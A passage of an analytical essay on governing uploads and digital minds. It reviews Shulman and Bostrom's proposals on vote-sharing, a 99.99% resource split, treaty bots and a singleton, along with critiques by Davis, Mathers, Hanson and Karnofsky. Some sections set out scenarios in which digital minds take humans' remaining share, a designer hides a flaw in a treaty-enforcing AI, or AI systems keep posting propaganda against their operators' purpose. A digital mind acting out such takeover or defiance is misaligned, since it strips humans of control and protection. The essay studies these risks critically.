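Any limit on copying will produce illegal copies, and many of them will be victims. The protective services that Bostrom and Shulman propose for digital minds would need inspectors and hardware on which rescued uploads could run. A legal copy's bond could pay for this, but an illegal copy would have no bond, so the state would have to pay and recover the money from her maker. Limiting her vote would remove one reason to create her, but it would also penalise her for someone else's crime. A fairer law would protect her in full from the start and delay only her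 vote.

### Would shared votes make second-class citizens?

After 20 months in the example, uploads would be 99.9% of the citizens and have 0.1% of the votes, so a human's vote would count about a million times as much as an upload's. Democracies tolerate some inequality of this kind, but far less. Wyoming and California each have two US senators, so a resident of Wyoming has nearly 70 times as much representation in the Senate as a Californian.

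Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer a partial defence. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they argue that anyone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life is a full and equal person. They think an AI system could in principle meet this standard even if it felt nothing. But they don't think artificial persons should automatically live under rules designed for beings with one body and one life. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or live as two peoples with separate ones, perhaps with a right to move between them.

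This defence is weaker for uploads, who begin with human memories and attachments. Separate constitutions could put Nora's upload and her husband under different governments. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also worry that humans can't imagine the point of view of a person who may have no inner life. Humans can more easily imagine waking up as an upload and asking whether the rules are fair.

A better defence of vote-sharing is that the law needn't mention uploads. It could apply to anyone who makes an adult copy of herself, including a human who survives a scan. Parents don't lose half their votes when a child turns 18, but the child has had 18 years to become a different person, while a new copy has the same opinions as someone who already votes.

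That reason disappears as the copy builds a life of her own. After 30 years she may disagree with her maker about everything, and it would then be hard to defend giving her only a millionth of a vote. The state could give each copy a full vote after 18 years. It would have to count calendar years, because an upload who runs a thousand times faster than a human experiences 18 years in about a week. But she would then experience 18,000 years before getting a full vote.

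Once a trillion copies reached voting age, they would still outvote the humans. Vote-sharing with a waiting period therefore gives a country time to protect its human minority, but in the long run the country would also have to limit copying or accept that uploads will govern.

Nearly everyone who writes the first rules will be human, and they may not be generous to digital minds. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad gave a median forecast that, ten years after the first digital mind is created, 60% of citizens would believe such minds exist. But they expected only a minority of citizens to support wider civil rights for them. Their median estimate was a 37.5% chance that digital minds' rights will become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics.

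### A small share of a very large economy

If uploads will eventually govern, humans need a reason to think they will keep some share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom address this by comparing three ways to divide all resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", their term for minds that get far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. An upload might qualify because she needs few resources to run, or because she can experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. An AI system might get even more well-being from the same resources if someone designed it to feel more intense pleasure or never to get bored.

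| Division | By total well-being | By ordinary human standards |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Far below the best | Best |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | Best | Disastrous |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps over 90% as good as the best |

A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the 99.99% division because it sacrifices almost none of the well-being the utilitarian wants and, they think, takes little from humans. It also limits the damage if either side's moral view is mistaken, and gives both sides less reason to fight.

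Mathers objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individual claims with collective ones. They list fast copying among the reasons digital minds might be super-beneficiaries, but a large population doesn't make any of its members better at turning resources into well-being. He is right about the definition of a super-beneficiary, and an upload that costs as much to run as a human costs to support wouldn't have a stronger claim than the human just because she had a million copies. But the political difficulty remains, since a large population of copies is enough to win elections and exhaust a fund.

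Mathers also notes that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain their 90% figure. They presumably assume that extra wealth helps people less as they get richer. In one common model, each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of well-being. Going from 0.01% of total resources to 100% takes four tenfold increases. If total resources were a million times what humans need for a life that is just worth living, humans with 0.01% would have only a third of the well-being they would have with everything. To reach 90%, the total would have to be 10^40 times that need. The figure is more plausible if well-being stops rising at some level of wealth, but Mathers notes that Bostrom once suggested future humans might find expensive new ways to live better.

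Whether 0.01% is enough also depends on timing. In the country with the $10 trillion fund, 0.01% of the fund would give each human $1 a year. For 0.01% to provide $10,000 each, the economy would have to produce $100 quadrillion a year. If it started at $10 trillion and doubled every month, it would get there in a little over 13 months, and humans would need much more than 0.01% in the meantime.

In their later list, Bostrom and Shulman suggest more generous minimums. Everyone should have a fantastically good life and at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the reachable universe, which comes to a total of 0.0008% for eight billion people. They think there is a weaker but still plausible case for giving present-day humanity a significant share, such as 10%.

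### May we design minds to keep the bargain?

In *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, Davis calls the 99.99% division a great deal and wishes there were a way to make it. Humans might agree to it before digital minds became powerful, but afterwards the digital minds could take the remaining 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans and who would pass this wish on to the minds they design. They compare this to how societies pay to protect the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

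Shulman and Bostrom then ask whether creating minds for this purpose would be wrong. Many people would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to make the child respect existing institutions, even if the procedure were safe. They see two differences with a digital mind. A programmer has to give an AI some preferences, so there may be no natural version to leave alone. And the AI might have no hidden desires that conflict with its respect for humans, whereas an engineered child could grow up guilty and frustrated.

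Neither difference applies to an upload. An upload has a natural version, the unedited scan, and a person's brain is full of other desires that an edit could suppress. The argument therefore supports designing new AI minds more than editing Nora's upload. A state that wanted protective uploads could instead scan people who already cared about humans, and most uploads would have human relatives to care about.

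The plan is also politically dangerous. A government that can create a majority to protect human rights can use the same power to keep itself in office. Vote-sharing is meant to stop mass-produced supporters from deciding elections, but this plan would mass-produce supporters of one constitutional rule. A safer version would let the designed minds block laws that take away humans' basic protections, but give them no extra votes on anything else.

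### Are the proposals too human?

Davis finds the later list "too conservative, too anthropomorphic". He thinks words like "rights" and "consent" suit creatures that evolved to resist being used, but may not suit a mind whose makers chose its desires. In his example, a political campaign trains AI systems to post propaganda, and they keep posting after their candidate loses. The mistake was creating minds that want something nobody else wants. Freedom of speech seems the wrong way to decide whether to silence them. A human can live with being silenced, but a mind trained only to post might feel as if it couldn't breathe.

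A commenter writing as one of the list's authors calls it "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". He accepts that analogies with humans probably work poorly here, but thinks reasoning from first principles may be just as unreliable, so he would use both.

The objection applies more strongly to designed minds than to ordinary uploads. Nora's upload inherited a resistance to being used from the evolved human brain it was copied from, so the vote would protect her much as it protected Nora. It would protect her less if a company had edited her to want only what the company wants, because she would then vote for the company.

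Davis also argues that people cooperate partly because they evolved among others about as strong as themselves, and that they have treated weaker animals badly. If digital minds, including uploads, become much stronger than we are, we will be in the animals' position. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a related argument from Rawls, who thought that people have reason to accept fair rules when none of them can dominate the rest and resources are moderately scarce. Uploads who can copy themselves and need no food may not need human cooperation. A constitution for humans and uploads would then depend on the uploads' sense of justice and affection for humans, so choosing decent people to scan would matter more than designing a clever voting rule.

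### Could one country keep such rules?

A country that limited copying would face competition from abroad, and its employers could evade the quota with hidden copies of themselves, as they could a minimum wage for uploads. Hanson told Gizmodo that enforcing such a minimum wage might take draconian measures. A quota has the same problem because it raises wages in the same way.

Hanson also expects that if most governments were cautious about the first uploads, the upload economy would grow in the few places that welcomed it, and those places would soon dominate the world. He thinks the rules most likely to survive are those that make an economy more competitive, such as intellectual property laws that encourage innovation.

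When growth is this fast, even mild rules can leave an economy far behind. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One doubles every 30 days, and the other doubles every 33 days because it limits copying. After two years, the first economy is about 4.6 times as large. If the doubling times were 15 and 16.5 years instead, the difference after two years would be less than 1%.

Shulman expects countries to abandon such limits rather than fall behind. If they don't, a less regulated country could become strong enough to impose its values on them. It might also be more willing to fight. He imagines two countries, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary uploads would see a 90% chance of death as a catastrophe. But a superorganism, whose members accept deletion for the group, might see the loss as routine,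 because it could make new copies once it had built new hardware.

Competition threatens some of Shulman and Bostrom's rules much more than others. Sharing votes among copies doesn't slow production, so a country could keep that rule even if its neighbours didn't. Permits, large bonds and generous payments are harder to keep because they raise costs. Competition could even help uploads who own themselves, since they could move to a fairer country by sending a file, though uploads whose owners control the file couldn't do this.

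The pressure on a country to relax its limits on uploads also depends on whether uploads are worth copying when the rules take effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI and dexterous robots could mine materials, assemble more robots and build more factories, so that a shortage of human labour would no longer hold back industry. If AI did this more cheaply than uploads, a country that limited uploads would give up little growth. It would face much more pressure to relax its rules for AI than its rules for uploads.

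Bostrom and Shulman don't want the most ethical countries or companies to adopt rules so costly that they fall behind, and would prefer several countries to act together. The agreement would have to cover space, where they expect most future resources and people to be. A country that claimed those resources first could outgrow the others until they were powerless against it.

### A single authority and its danger

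An agreement works only if each side can detect cheating. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that two rivals jointly trust to enforce a treaty. The technically weaker side could design the system and the stronger side could inspect it, since a stronger designer might hide a flaw that the weaker side couldn't find. But this arrangement fails if the weaker side can't build a good enough system, and that side might not know whether its system is good enough.

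Shulman thinks that joint inspection teams from many countries could eventually grow into a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single authority at the top of the world order. Such an authority could limit copying everywhere, so no country would lose by obeying. It could also stop clans from making risky changes to their minds to keep up with rivals. Shulman fears that without it, competition could produce a population that earlier humans and uploads would consider worthless. In space, colonists who put nearly all their resources into expanding faster could crowd out those who used some to live well.

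The same authority could establish a permanent tyranny. Its police could be short-lived loyal copies, and there would be no foreign army to defeat it and no country to flee to. Shulman recognises this danger and recommends choosing and testing the first uploads carefully so that any authority they later formed would be benevolent, but this would give great power to whoever chose them.

A treaty with a short list of duties would be less dangerous than a world government. Countries could agree to limit how fast uploads multiply, to ban torturing them, and to let each other inspect large data centres, while keeping their own armies, courts and elections. This would give up some of the protection against cheating that Shulman wants, but if one country fell under a dictator, the others would still be independent.

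### Early rules that can't be undone

Laws usually change because rulers die and younger people disagree with them. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, points out that uploads needn't age or die, and that whoever controls their virtual world can control what happens in it. The software could reset the whole community, including its people, to an earlier state whenever a different leader or religion began to gain influence. A government could use this power to keep a dictator in office or to protect human rights. Karnofsky therefore thinks that the early years could irreversibly determine whether the result is very good or very bad.

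Karnofsky discusses a gap in his argument in a later essay, *Weak point in “most important century”*. He accepts that technology might not end competition between societies, since a government that controls everything on its own servers can still lose a war. But one country might win a decisive lead, or several might divide up space and agree not to attack each other. He describes three possible long-run outcomes: governments fix whatever rules they like, competition fills the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive minds, or people deliberately preserve a world that can still change. He says he is far from confident about any of this.

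He also notes that a free society can become a permanent dictatorship at any time, and that this change can't be reversed. Suppose each generation of uploads has a 1% chance of making its government permanent. After 100 generations, the chance that one of them has done so is 63%. If a generation lasts 25 years and uploads run a thousand times faster than humans, 100 generations pass in two and a half calendar years. A society could lower the risk by building better safeguards, but humans would have very little time to notice a mistake.

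Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. This advice counts against designing minds who can never stop supporting a particular political arrangement. It also conflicts with humans' desire for security, because a guaranteed share of resources provides little security if a majority can cancel it next month. A constitution could address this conflict by making a few protections very hard to repeal, such as the bans on slavery and torture and a minimum income for existing humans. Copying quotas and the formula for sharing votes could expire every few years unless legislators renewed them. Nobody should be able to enforce even the lasting protections by editing or resetting people who want to repeal them.
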